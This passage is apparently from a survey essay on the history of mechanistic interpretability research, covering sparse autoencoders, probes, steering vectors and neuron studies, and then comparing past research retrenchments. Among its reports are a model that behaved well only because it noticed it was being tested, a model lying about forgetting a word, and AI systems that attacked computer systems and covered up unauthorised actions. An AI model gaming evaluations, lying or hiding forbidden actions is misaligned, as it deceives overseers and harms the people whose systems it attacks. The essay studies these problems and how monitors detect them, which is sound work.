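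The penalty makes the SAE always understate how strongly a feature is active. If feature A is active at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, so it outputs 1 − *λ*/2, or 0.9 if *λ* is 0.2. The penalty can also lead the SAE to invent features. In the triangle above, A and B together produce an activity of length 1, halfway between their arrows. If they nearly always occur together, the SAE can represent the pair with one new direction, for a penalty of *λ*, instead of two, for a penalty of 2*λ*. More generally, researchers wanted features that a person could understand, and the loss doesn't measure that.

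Researchers nevertheless had good reasons to think sparse autoencoders were the missing tool. The method addressed the one obstacle that had stopped them from extending circuit analysis to language models. It did not require anyone to guess the features in advance, so it might reveal dangers no one had thought to look for. It was also simple enough to run on billions of examples. Anthropic found that it worked, and at about the same time *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) independently reported that it did.

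### From one layer to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer language model that had 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded similarly.

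To find out whether the other features were as clear, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons seem interpretable only when they fire strongly. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the group regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. A score of 0 meant Jermyn couldn't suggest what a neuron was for.

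They also had Anthropic's chatbot Claude write an explanation of each feature, and tested whether it helped predict which tokens the feature would make more likely. The predictions were right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This gap is much smaller than the one in Jermyn's scores. When they replaced the layer's activity with the SAE's copy, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it got from that layer.

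The features were clearly better than neurons, at least in a very small model. The main open question was whether the method would work on a large one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues answered it in May 2024 in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on average per token.

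Many of these features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to mistakes in computer code in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behavior and did not merely accompany the topic.

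Humans did less of the scoring this time. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well pieces of text matched a feature's description on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers had picked straightforward features as examples, and text that strongly activated them nearly always matched their descriptions. They also used the earlier method to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features again did better on average.

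Some features were related to lying, power-seeking and secrecy. In one test, the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word on request. When the researchers strengthened a feature for inner conflict, it repeated the word and admitted that it couldn't forget. They had corrected a falsehood by changing a feature inside the model, but only on a single prompt. Templeton and colleagues also warned that a model can represent lying, and even be able to lie, without lying to its users.

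The list of features was far from complete. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They thought the full list was probably orders of magnitude longer, and that finding every feature with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. This was a serious problem by the standard of 2022, under which safety depended on listing every feature.

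Templeton and colleagues also compared features with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. The probes did worse, but they were trained on only the few examples the researchers had used to find each feature. The researchers said they did not yet know whether features had a real advantage in practice, and later tests addressed this.

### Early dissent

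Some safety researchers had doubted the whole approach well before these results. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began a series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that interpretability methods should be judged by whether engineers could do something useful with them, and that mechanistic interpretability had produced few methods that met this standard. He thought too much of the work consisted of toy problems, hand-picked examples and explanations that nobody had tested against a rival method. He wanted standard tests, such as finding a flaw that someone had planted in a network.

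He also set a challenge to work out the hidden rules that two small networks had learned. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within a few months. That was a fair answer to the suggestion that the methods couldn't recover anything unknown, but the networks were tiny and someone already knew the rules. The blind scoring in *Towards Monosemanticity* later addressed part of the complaint about hand-picked examples, but not the complaint about usefulness.

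Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety in France, went further in August 2023 with a post titled *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He thought detecting deception by looking inside a network was far out of reach, and that other methods were more promising. Deception might not correspond to any one feature, since it could arise from harmless-looking parts working together. He also worried that interpretability was attracting too many newcomers to AI safety.

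Nanda had already given a partial answer to both critics in his AXRP interview. He thought that even if a team needed two years to check one system for misalignment, that would be "reasonably useful", though a check that took a day would be much better. He also thought it could be a mistake to demand practical results from basic science too early. These are reasonable arguments for doing the research, but Nanda was defending a weaker goal than the guarantee Elhage and colleagues had hoped for, since such a check might miss something. Segerie's point about deception applies even to a complete list of features. To answer it, researchers would have to understand how the features work together, which in 2023 they could do only for small circuits.

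Olah (2023) acknowledged the obstacles in *Interpretability Dreams*, presenting superposition as the immediate one and the size of large models as a later one. He and the critics mostly disagreed about whether researchers would overcome them in time.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Public ambition for interpretability peaked in April 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the field's goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model, and wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

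His evidence included newer work on circuits, in which a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". He also described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This was close to the kind of test Casper had asked for, though it doesn't show that the teams needed the tools.

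The essay gave two dates that are hard to reconcile. Besides the 2027 goal, Amodei bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal may reflect how soon he thought interpretability would be needed as much as the pace of the research. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how such systems worked.

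The target, a scan that finds most problems, was also less demanding than the hope of 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model would never deceive. Researchers were still far from reaching it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. His count included dead features, and the 12 million live ones were about 1 percent of a billion.

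Amodei urged other companies to invest more in interpretability and told researchers that it was an ideal time to join the field. The press focused on the nearer date, as in Gülen's (2025) headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

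## Interpretability: the revisions of 2025 and 2026

By the time Amodei published his essay in April 2025, some researchers already had doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main tool for reaching his goal. One reason was that a model predicts text less well when researchers replace its internal activity with the SAE's copy, as Bricken and colleagues had done. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual ways of reporting this loss hid how large it was. A language model with one of the best SAEs inserted at a single layer usually did no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

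A small increase in error can be equivalent to a large loss of computing power, because error falls very slowly as developers use more computing power. If error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a realistic figure for language models, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has an error only 12 percent higher. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, and Nanda both basically agreed with Bushnaq, though Nanda pointed out that converting error into computing power is hard to do accurately and still guessed that SAEs could be useful.

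### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The lost information would matter less if SAEs let people do something they couldn't do before. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do this. They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that had an objective score, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a chatbot into complying.

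The baseline was a linear probe, which gives each request the score

*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the activity of one layer as the model reads the request. Training chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* that best separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. An SAE probe calculates its score in the same way, but from the SAE's features, and it may use only *k* of them. With *k* = 1, it is a single feature with a cut-off.

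Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do well on requests like those in its training set, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples. A probe that uses only a few features, for things like danger or violence, should be less prone to this.

The team used a chat version of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. The 4,046 training examples came from one collection of harmful requests and another of ordinary instructions, with several jailbreaks added. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. To make the task harder, the team also turned harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words or repeat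 the text in capitals.

The score in the table below is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Familiar requests | Out-of-distribution requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | above 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | failed to fit the training examples | worse than the linear probe |
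| About 20 SAE features | nearly perfect | worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activity | 0.002 lower than on the original | 0.048 lower than on the original |

The SAE probes therefore fell short on the unfamiliar requests, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Part of the reason, shown in the last row, is that the SAE's copy kept nearly everything a probe needed for familiar requests but lost more than 25 times as much on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its SAEs did badly because they were trained on general text rather than conversations. Tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and retraining them from scratch on conversations did no better.

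SAEs helped the team find flaws in its data before the comparison began. While looking for SAE features that separated harmful from harmless examples, the team found one that seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar differences, which presumably also made the linear probe more reliable on unfamiliar requests. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to SAEs. But Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had found flaws of this kind without an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

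Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on a wide variety of datasets. Smith and colleagues report that SAE probes rarely did better in this comparison, and mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples. SAE probes also did better when a dataset tested a simple concept that matched a single feature. One feature classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical about as accurately as a standard dataset's own labels, because those labels contained so many errors.

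Other groups got mixed results. Anthropic researchers found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the request. Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that this method did not consistently beat a better-designed probe that used no SAE. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

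### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues decided to set aside basic research on SAEs because they thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and guessed that the subfield had invested too much in them. Their own result alone would not have changed their minds, but other groups had found SAEs disappointing for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and for steering its behaviour. Most successes against a proper baseline involved narrow tasks, such as recognising regular expressions, which programmers use to search text. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

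This is a good argument about how useful SAEs were in 2025, but it doesn't explain why they failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAEs might also have learned the right features badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these problems occurred together. They were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some jobs, such as investigating puzzling model failures.

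The task also suited the linear probe. The probe scored so close to 1 that an SAE could at best have tied, although the team would have found a near tie encouraging. More importantly, a linear probe needs labelled examples of the danger it is meant to detect. Researchers had hoped SAEs would reveal dangers nobody had thought of, and a test with labelled requests can't measure that. The question-mark feature was a small example of such a discovery, though it revealed more about the team's data than about the model.

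Smith and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually scored SAEs. They averaged how understandable the features were, which gives a rare feature the same weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose an SAE has 99,000 clear features, each active on one token in a million, and 1,000 obscure ones, each active on half of all tokens. Ninety-nine percent of its features are clear, but an average token activates 500 obscure features and only 0.1 clear ones. The team recommended weighting each feature by how often it is active. It also changed the training penalty, which nearly eliminated very common features but made the copy slightly less accurate.

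### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the team extended this reasoning from SAEs to interpretability as a whole. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) said the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would focus on specific problems relevant to AGI safety. It also urged other researchers with the same goals to do the same.

Nanda and colleagues' main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test and behaved well for that reason. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by using a steering vector, which works like this:

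1. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ mainly in the property they care about, here whether the situation looks like a test. They record the activity of a layer each time.
2. The difference between the two recordings, **v**, is a direction that roughly represents the property.
3. While the model is running, they replace the layer's activity **x** with **x** − *α***v**, where *α* sets the strength of the change.

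Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases when Lindsey's team subtracted a vector meant to capture the model's belief that it was being tested. The most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. The team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that useful work doesn't require a deep understanding, but they acknowledged that subtracting a vector can have side effects, so it is hard to show that the extra misbehaviour appeared because the model no longer thought it was in a test.

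Nanda and colleagues recommended that each project have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. They advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to invent new ones only when these fail. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but the team set a limit of about two weeks before they would look for a proxy task to check their findings. They also warned against trusting such tasks too much. A lie detector that picks up only a model's explicit plans to lie could pass a test and miss real deception.

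Nanda and colleagues applied the same standard to their own past work. They had spent 2024 making SAEs reproduce activity more accurately with fewer active features, and now thought this had told them little about whether SAEs were useful. It was unclear what it meant for an error to fall but stay above zero. They also listed obstacles to full understanding that better SAEs might not remove. When a researcher switches off one component of a network, others can compensate and hide what it did. Newer models also reason at length and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction.

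Nanda told the AXRP podcast in 2023 that he wanted to understand what a system was really thinking. In the introduction to a later interview, the podcaster Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of that hope probably dead. The idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", Nanda said in a passage reposted on the forum Tildes, and he didn't expect the robust guarantees that some people wanted. He was revising a goal he had helped promote, not judging everyone else's work. His team described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and said it might yet succeed.

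Partial understanding had been useful before, sometimes long before SAEs. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions a 2013 method for tracing a network's answers. Its inventors used it to find a record-setting image classifier. The paper also mentions induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. The discovery of these heads led to better designs for another family of language models. These examples fit the pragmatic programme well, although they improved performance more than safety.

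The programme's critics worried about what it would leave out. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers spend effort studying a model's internals but then have to compete with methods that don't, so only work that outperforms those methods survives, whether or not it leads to any understanding. The objection is partly right, because basic research often takes longer than a test allows. But Nanda and colleagues had included tests of understanding. In one of their examples, a team trains a hidden goal into a model, and researchers who don't know the goal try to find it.

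### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao replied soon afterwards in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking personally and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compared partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages, which each give a little information and can easily leave the programmer with a false picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that AGI would probably differ a lot from current models, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands could stop working without warning.

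Gao rejected the complaint that ambitious research lacked good tests, saying it had plenty. For example, researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what an explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers had to use weaker ones. Gao saw this as a sign that there was a lot of progress to measure, but also as an incentive problem, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older result.

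Gao's main evidence was that circuits had become simpler. In 2022, researchers had explained how a language model performs one simple task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and their explanation left out the model's neurons. Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To check a circuit, the group replaced everything outside it with average values and confirmed that the model could still do the task.

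That is a large improvement, but the group trained new, more interpretable models instead of explaining existing ones. Even in those models, randomly chosen neurons were much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. Gao hoped the work could lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and then to larger ones. Gao conceded that a complete explanation might be impossible, but thought the potential benefits justified the attempt.

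One commenter doubted that the goal made sense. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and a large network contains far more detail than anyone can check. The commenter asked how research that settled for much more reliable answers would differ from the pragmatic kind. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that partial methods have a weakness. Training a model to avoid triggering a detector also encourages it to hide what the detector looks for, while developers who understood the cause of the bad behaviour might be able to correct the cause instead.

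In August 2026 some researchers at Anthropic were still working towards the original goal. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) described an ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program, and studied an obstacle that would remain even with a perfect list of features. A model's components pass information through shared activations that have too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so the weights can appear to connect unrelated features.

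### Back to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had never needed SAEs to untangle networks. Cammarata had written *Zoom In* with Olah and others, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay withdraws some of the best-known evidence from *Zoom In*, a car signal spread over several dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

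Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in that study. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. When Cammarata used later design improvements but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If lack of space causes superposition, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is strong evidence about image classifiers, although it depends on one researcher's judgement of what counts as interpretable.

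For language models, the argument needs a slightly more complicated picture of a neuron. In many current models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input **x** and multiplies them, after passing one through a gate *g* that is close to zero for strongly negative values:

*a* = *g*(**p** · **x**) × (**q** · **x**)

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed direction **d** to the model's shared activity. Because *a* can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the activity in two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these its poles and counts them separately.

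Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their small model an interpretability score of 0, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

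Some of it also comes from how one counts. A neuron with unrelated meanings at its two poles would once have counted as having several meanings, but now counts as two clean poles. Cammarata also counts related meanings as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated. Tracking how a neuron develops during training is a fair way to check, but a generous rater could find a connection between almost any two meanings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages as precise.

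A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more systematically in a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the model's error rose by 2.9 percent. By the rough conversion given earlier, this is like training the model with a little over half the computing power, a noticeable loss but much smaller than the one Bushnaq had estimated for inserting an SAE at a single layer.

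AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire. That model was 95 percent accurate at telling passages where a neuron fired from random text, a fairly easy test because recognising the topic is often enough. A harder test was to predict a neuron's activity token by token and replace the real activity with the predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have a single role that matters, but some have several unrelated ones.

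In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons do to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron they describe fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. This makes neurons easier to interpret, but someone monitoring a model for hacking would still want to know whether this neuron fired for the program or the Gospel author.

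*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with baselines, as Smith and colleagues had done with SAEs. It found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. Neurons therefore share the main weakness of SAEs as detectors, which is that a trained classifier usually does better when labels are available. But neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training.

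### How many neurons does an answer need?

Most of the evidence on how few neurons a model needs came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) therefore repeated that part of the work on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The table gives the results for the models without experts.

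| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. Tigges and colleagues reported that the model they studied kept 7.8 percent of its active neurons under their rule, but that figure excludes a group of neurons that is active on every token, which they left untouched. Including that group raises the share to about 18 percent.

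These results show that reading a model neuron by neuron remains an enormous job. At one neuron a second, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token. Cammarata's answer is to have AI agents run the experiments. The results don't show that individual neurons are unclear, since a model could have perfectly clean neurons and still use a great many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean* also does not test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

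In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that researchers had wanted interpretability in order to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations. It is also unknown whether the findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

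If Cammarata is right, much of the work on SAEs addressed a problem that networks mostly didn't have. The evidence isn't yet strong enough to conclude this, especially for language models. But the neuron studies have already revived hope of reading networks directly, a year after DeepMind's team gave up on fully understanding them.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was more closely identified with the original goal than any other team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) said that the team's primary focus had been a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also began research that describes a model's thinking at levels other than its smallest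 components.

Lindsey's reasons differ from those of Nanda's team, which stressed disappointing progress. Lindsey emphasises that safety work now needs interpretability, partly because developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect a model's activity directly.

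Interpretability researchers are also under pressure to explain why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey's team has spent a lot of effort on such cases. Lindsey also says Anthropic needs interpretability to anticipate how training will affect its models' alignment.

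The case that Lindsey's team has revised its ambitions is weaker than the case for DeepMind, because Lindsey doesn't call full understanding impossible and the team continues some basic research. But the team has clearly given the old goal lower priority. Its new horizon runs from about June 2027 to June 2028, close to Amodei's target of detecting most problems by 2027. Monitoring and investigating particular failures would contribute to that target without providing a complete account of a model.

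### Money and people

Wiblin describes mechanistic interpretability as having grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. This is an interviewer's estimate, not a count, but the subfield was clearly much larger by the time of Nanda's revision than when Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*.

DeepMind and Anthropic redirected their existing teams and did not present the changes as cuts. Work on neurons grew at both Goodfire and Anthropic in late 2026. These developments don't suggest a sudden loss of people, but they don't show whether the subfield's total funding rose or fell after the revisions. The money comes from company budgets, investors and grants, and one can rise while another falls. Investment in Goodfire also pays for commercial products and work in the life sciences, not only research on language models.

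Counting researchers by subject has also become harder. MATS, a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, might report a smaller share of fellows in mechanistic interpretability even if the same kind of people still joined. Nanda and colleagues say that their new research programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they don't much mind what it is called. A fellow who joined them to build a monitor from linear probes could count as an interpretability researcher one year and a monitoring researcher the next.

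## Do leading researchers' public statements cause the retrenchment?

Nanda's team at DeepMind and Lindsey's team at Anthropic both publicly lowered their aims. Many people who fund or join interpretability research read what these teams write, so one might expect the subfield to shrink. Older cases give some evidence on whether that usually happens, but there are few and their records are incomplete.

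### The cases side by side

| Case | Who lowered the ambition, and when | Worked in the subfield? | Money and staff before | Money and staff after | Rival method | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Bar-Hillel, 1959–60; the ALPAC committee, 1966 | Bar-Hillel yes; ALPAC had two former researchers | $2.1 million from the two largest US sponsors (1959) | $3.5 million from the same two (1964); little US funding after 1966 | Human translators | Systran, translators' aids |
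| Perceptrons | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | No, they were critics from symbolic AI | Three main groups (early 1960s) | One group (1969) | Symbolic AI | Adaptive filters, work in psychology and neuroscience |
| Expert systems | Schwartz of DARPA, 1987 | No, he ran the funding office | $5.2 million in one DARPA programme (1988) | $3 million (1990) | Ordinary workstations replaced Lisp machines | Business rules, about a third of the early commercial systems |
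| Certified robustness | Carlini, 2022, in part | He worked on attacks, not certificates | 11 competition teams (2022) | 7 teams (2023), 11 teams (2026) | Adversarial training, which gives no guarantee | The subfield itself |
| MIRI | Soares, 2020; Bourgon, 2024 | Yes, they ran the institute | Spending of $7.7 million (2020) | Spending of $6.5 million (2024), but little alignment research by 2025 | None that MIRI trusted | Agent foundations, now at Resolution |
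| Superalignment | OpenAI's managers, 2024 | No | About 25 people (May 2024) | No team | More testing of current models | Leike's alignment work, at Anthropic |
| Interpretability | Nanda's team, 2025; Lindsey's team, 2026 | Yes | Growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds | No known cut | Linear probes, steering vectors | Partial methods, and full understanding as a goal for some groups |

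The rows measure different things, so they can't show which subfield lost most. People who had worked towards the goal publicly gave it up in only three cases: machine translation, MIRI and interpretability. In the other cases, the judgement against the goal came mainly from rivals, a funder, an employer or a specialist in attacks.

Four explanations for the retrenchments are worth testing. Leading researchers' statements may have driven money and people away. Funders may have changed their priorities for their own reasons. A better or cheaper substitute may have appeared, or the technology may have failed when people tried to use it.

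### What followed the statements

*Perceptrons*, the best-known example, can't have caused the decline in neural network research, because the decline was already under way. Two of the three main groups had changed subject by the mid-1960s, several years before Minsky and Papert published the book. Some of the projects that ALPAC's report is said to have ended, at Washington, Michigan and Harvard, had also stopped before the report came out.

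Bar-Hillel did speak before the decline, and his case is the best test of an insider's influence. The two largest American sponsors of machine translation spent more in 1964 than in 1959. The National Science Foundation, which would seem the more receptive of the two to a logician's argument, more than doubled its grants. If Bar-Hillel frightened any sponsors, the effect did not last.

The warnings at the 1984 AI conference had no visible effect either. Federal spending on AI more than doubled over the next four years.

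Carlini's gloomy talk in 2022 probably doesn't explain why fewer teams entered the main verification competition the following year, although the timing fits. Teams had already begun to drop out before the talk, and in it he made an exception for certification.

MIRI had its best year for donations just after Soares's 2020 admission, largely because existing supporters gave cryptocurrency. The admission did change what people inside MIRI worked on, because those who made it also ran the institute. It is too early to judge the effects of the interpretability statements, since Nanda and colleagues published theirs only a year ago and Lindsey's is two days old.

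The statements that preceded cuts mostly came from people who controlled a budget or advised those who did. Schwartz, MIRI's leaders and OpenAI's managers could stop the work themselves. ALPAC advised the sponsors of machine translation at their request, and Lighthill did the same for the Science Research Council. Schank and Carlini could only try to persuade. Bar-Hillel is a partial exception. He wrote his 1959 report for the Office of Naval Research, but other agencies were paying more for the research.

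This pattern doesn't prove that commissioned reports cause cuts. A funder who orders an outside review often has doubts already and may want a respectable reason to act on them. Haigh thinks this was true of the Lighthill report. In such cases the report is part of the funder's decision, and the funder might have cut the money without it.

### Funders, substitutes and failures

Funders' priorities explain the size and timing of the cuts better than anything researchers said. ARPA favoured symbolic AI, so neural network groups were short of money regardless of what anyone wrote about them. DARPA's expert systems budget fell after Schwartz arrived. OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, then disbanded the team.

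But funders' priorities depend partly on research results. Schwartz cut expert systems partly because he thought the results were poor, and the programme might have kept its money if ABE, the general tool it had paid for, had worked. Widrow gave up on training networks with several layers because he couldn't make it work, not because of funders' priorities. The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic changed course without any announced cut.

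The parts of a subfield that suffer are the ones with a substitute. Human translators could supply the Air Force with better text than machine translation at a similar or lower price. General-purpose workstations ran AI programs well enough to ruin the makers of Lisp machines, but many companies kept the rules their programs used. Linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did and needed far fewer resources to train. Work can also lose support because a funder expects a substitute. ARIA cancelled its search for a machine-learning team because Dalrymple expected general AI models to do much of the job.

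A substitute matters only if it does the job people want done. Adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, so researchers have kept working on certification. MIRI had no better alignment method to switch to, and turned to politics instead.

Something had failed in most of the cases. Machine translations were hard to read, large rule bases were expensive to maintain, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Superalignment is the clearest exception, because OpenAI ended it before anyone could know whether its plan would work. Expert systems are a partial exception, because Gill's survey found that most of the systems companies abandoned had not missed their technical or economic targets.

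A subfield's technical failures are also a poor guide to when retrenchment will come. Sponsors kept paying for machine translation for years after Bar-Hillel had described its main weakness. A subfield can disappoint its users for years as long as its sponsor is patient and nothing cheaper does the same job.

Leaders' statements therefore play a smaller role, and probably a different one. Minsky and Papert's book did not drive out Widrow's group or SRI's, but it seems to have discouraged newcomers in the 1970s. Hutchins recalled that after the ALPAC report, people kept quiet about an interest in machine translation. Newcomers know less about a subfield than the people already in it, so they rely more on what others appear to think.

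### How a weak signal can move a crowd

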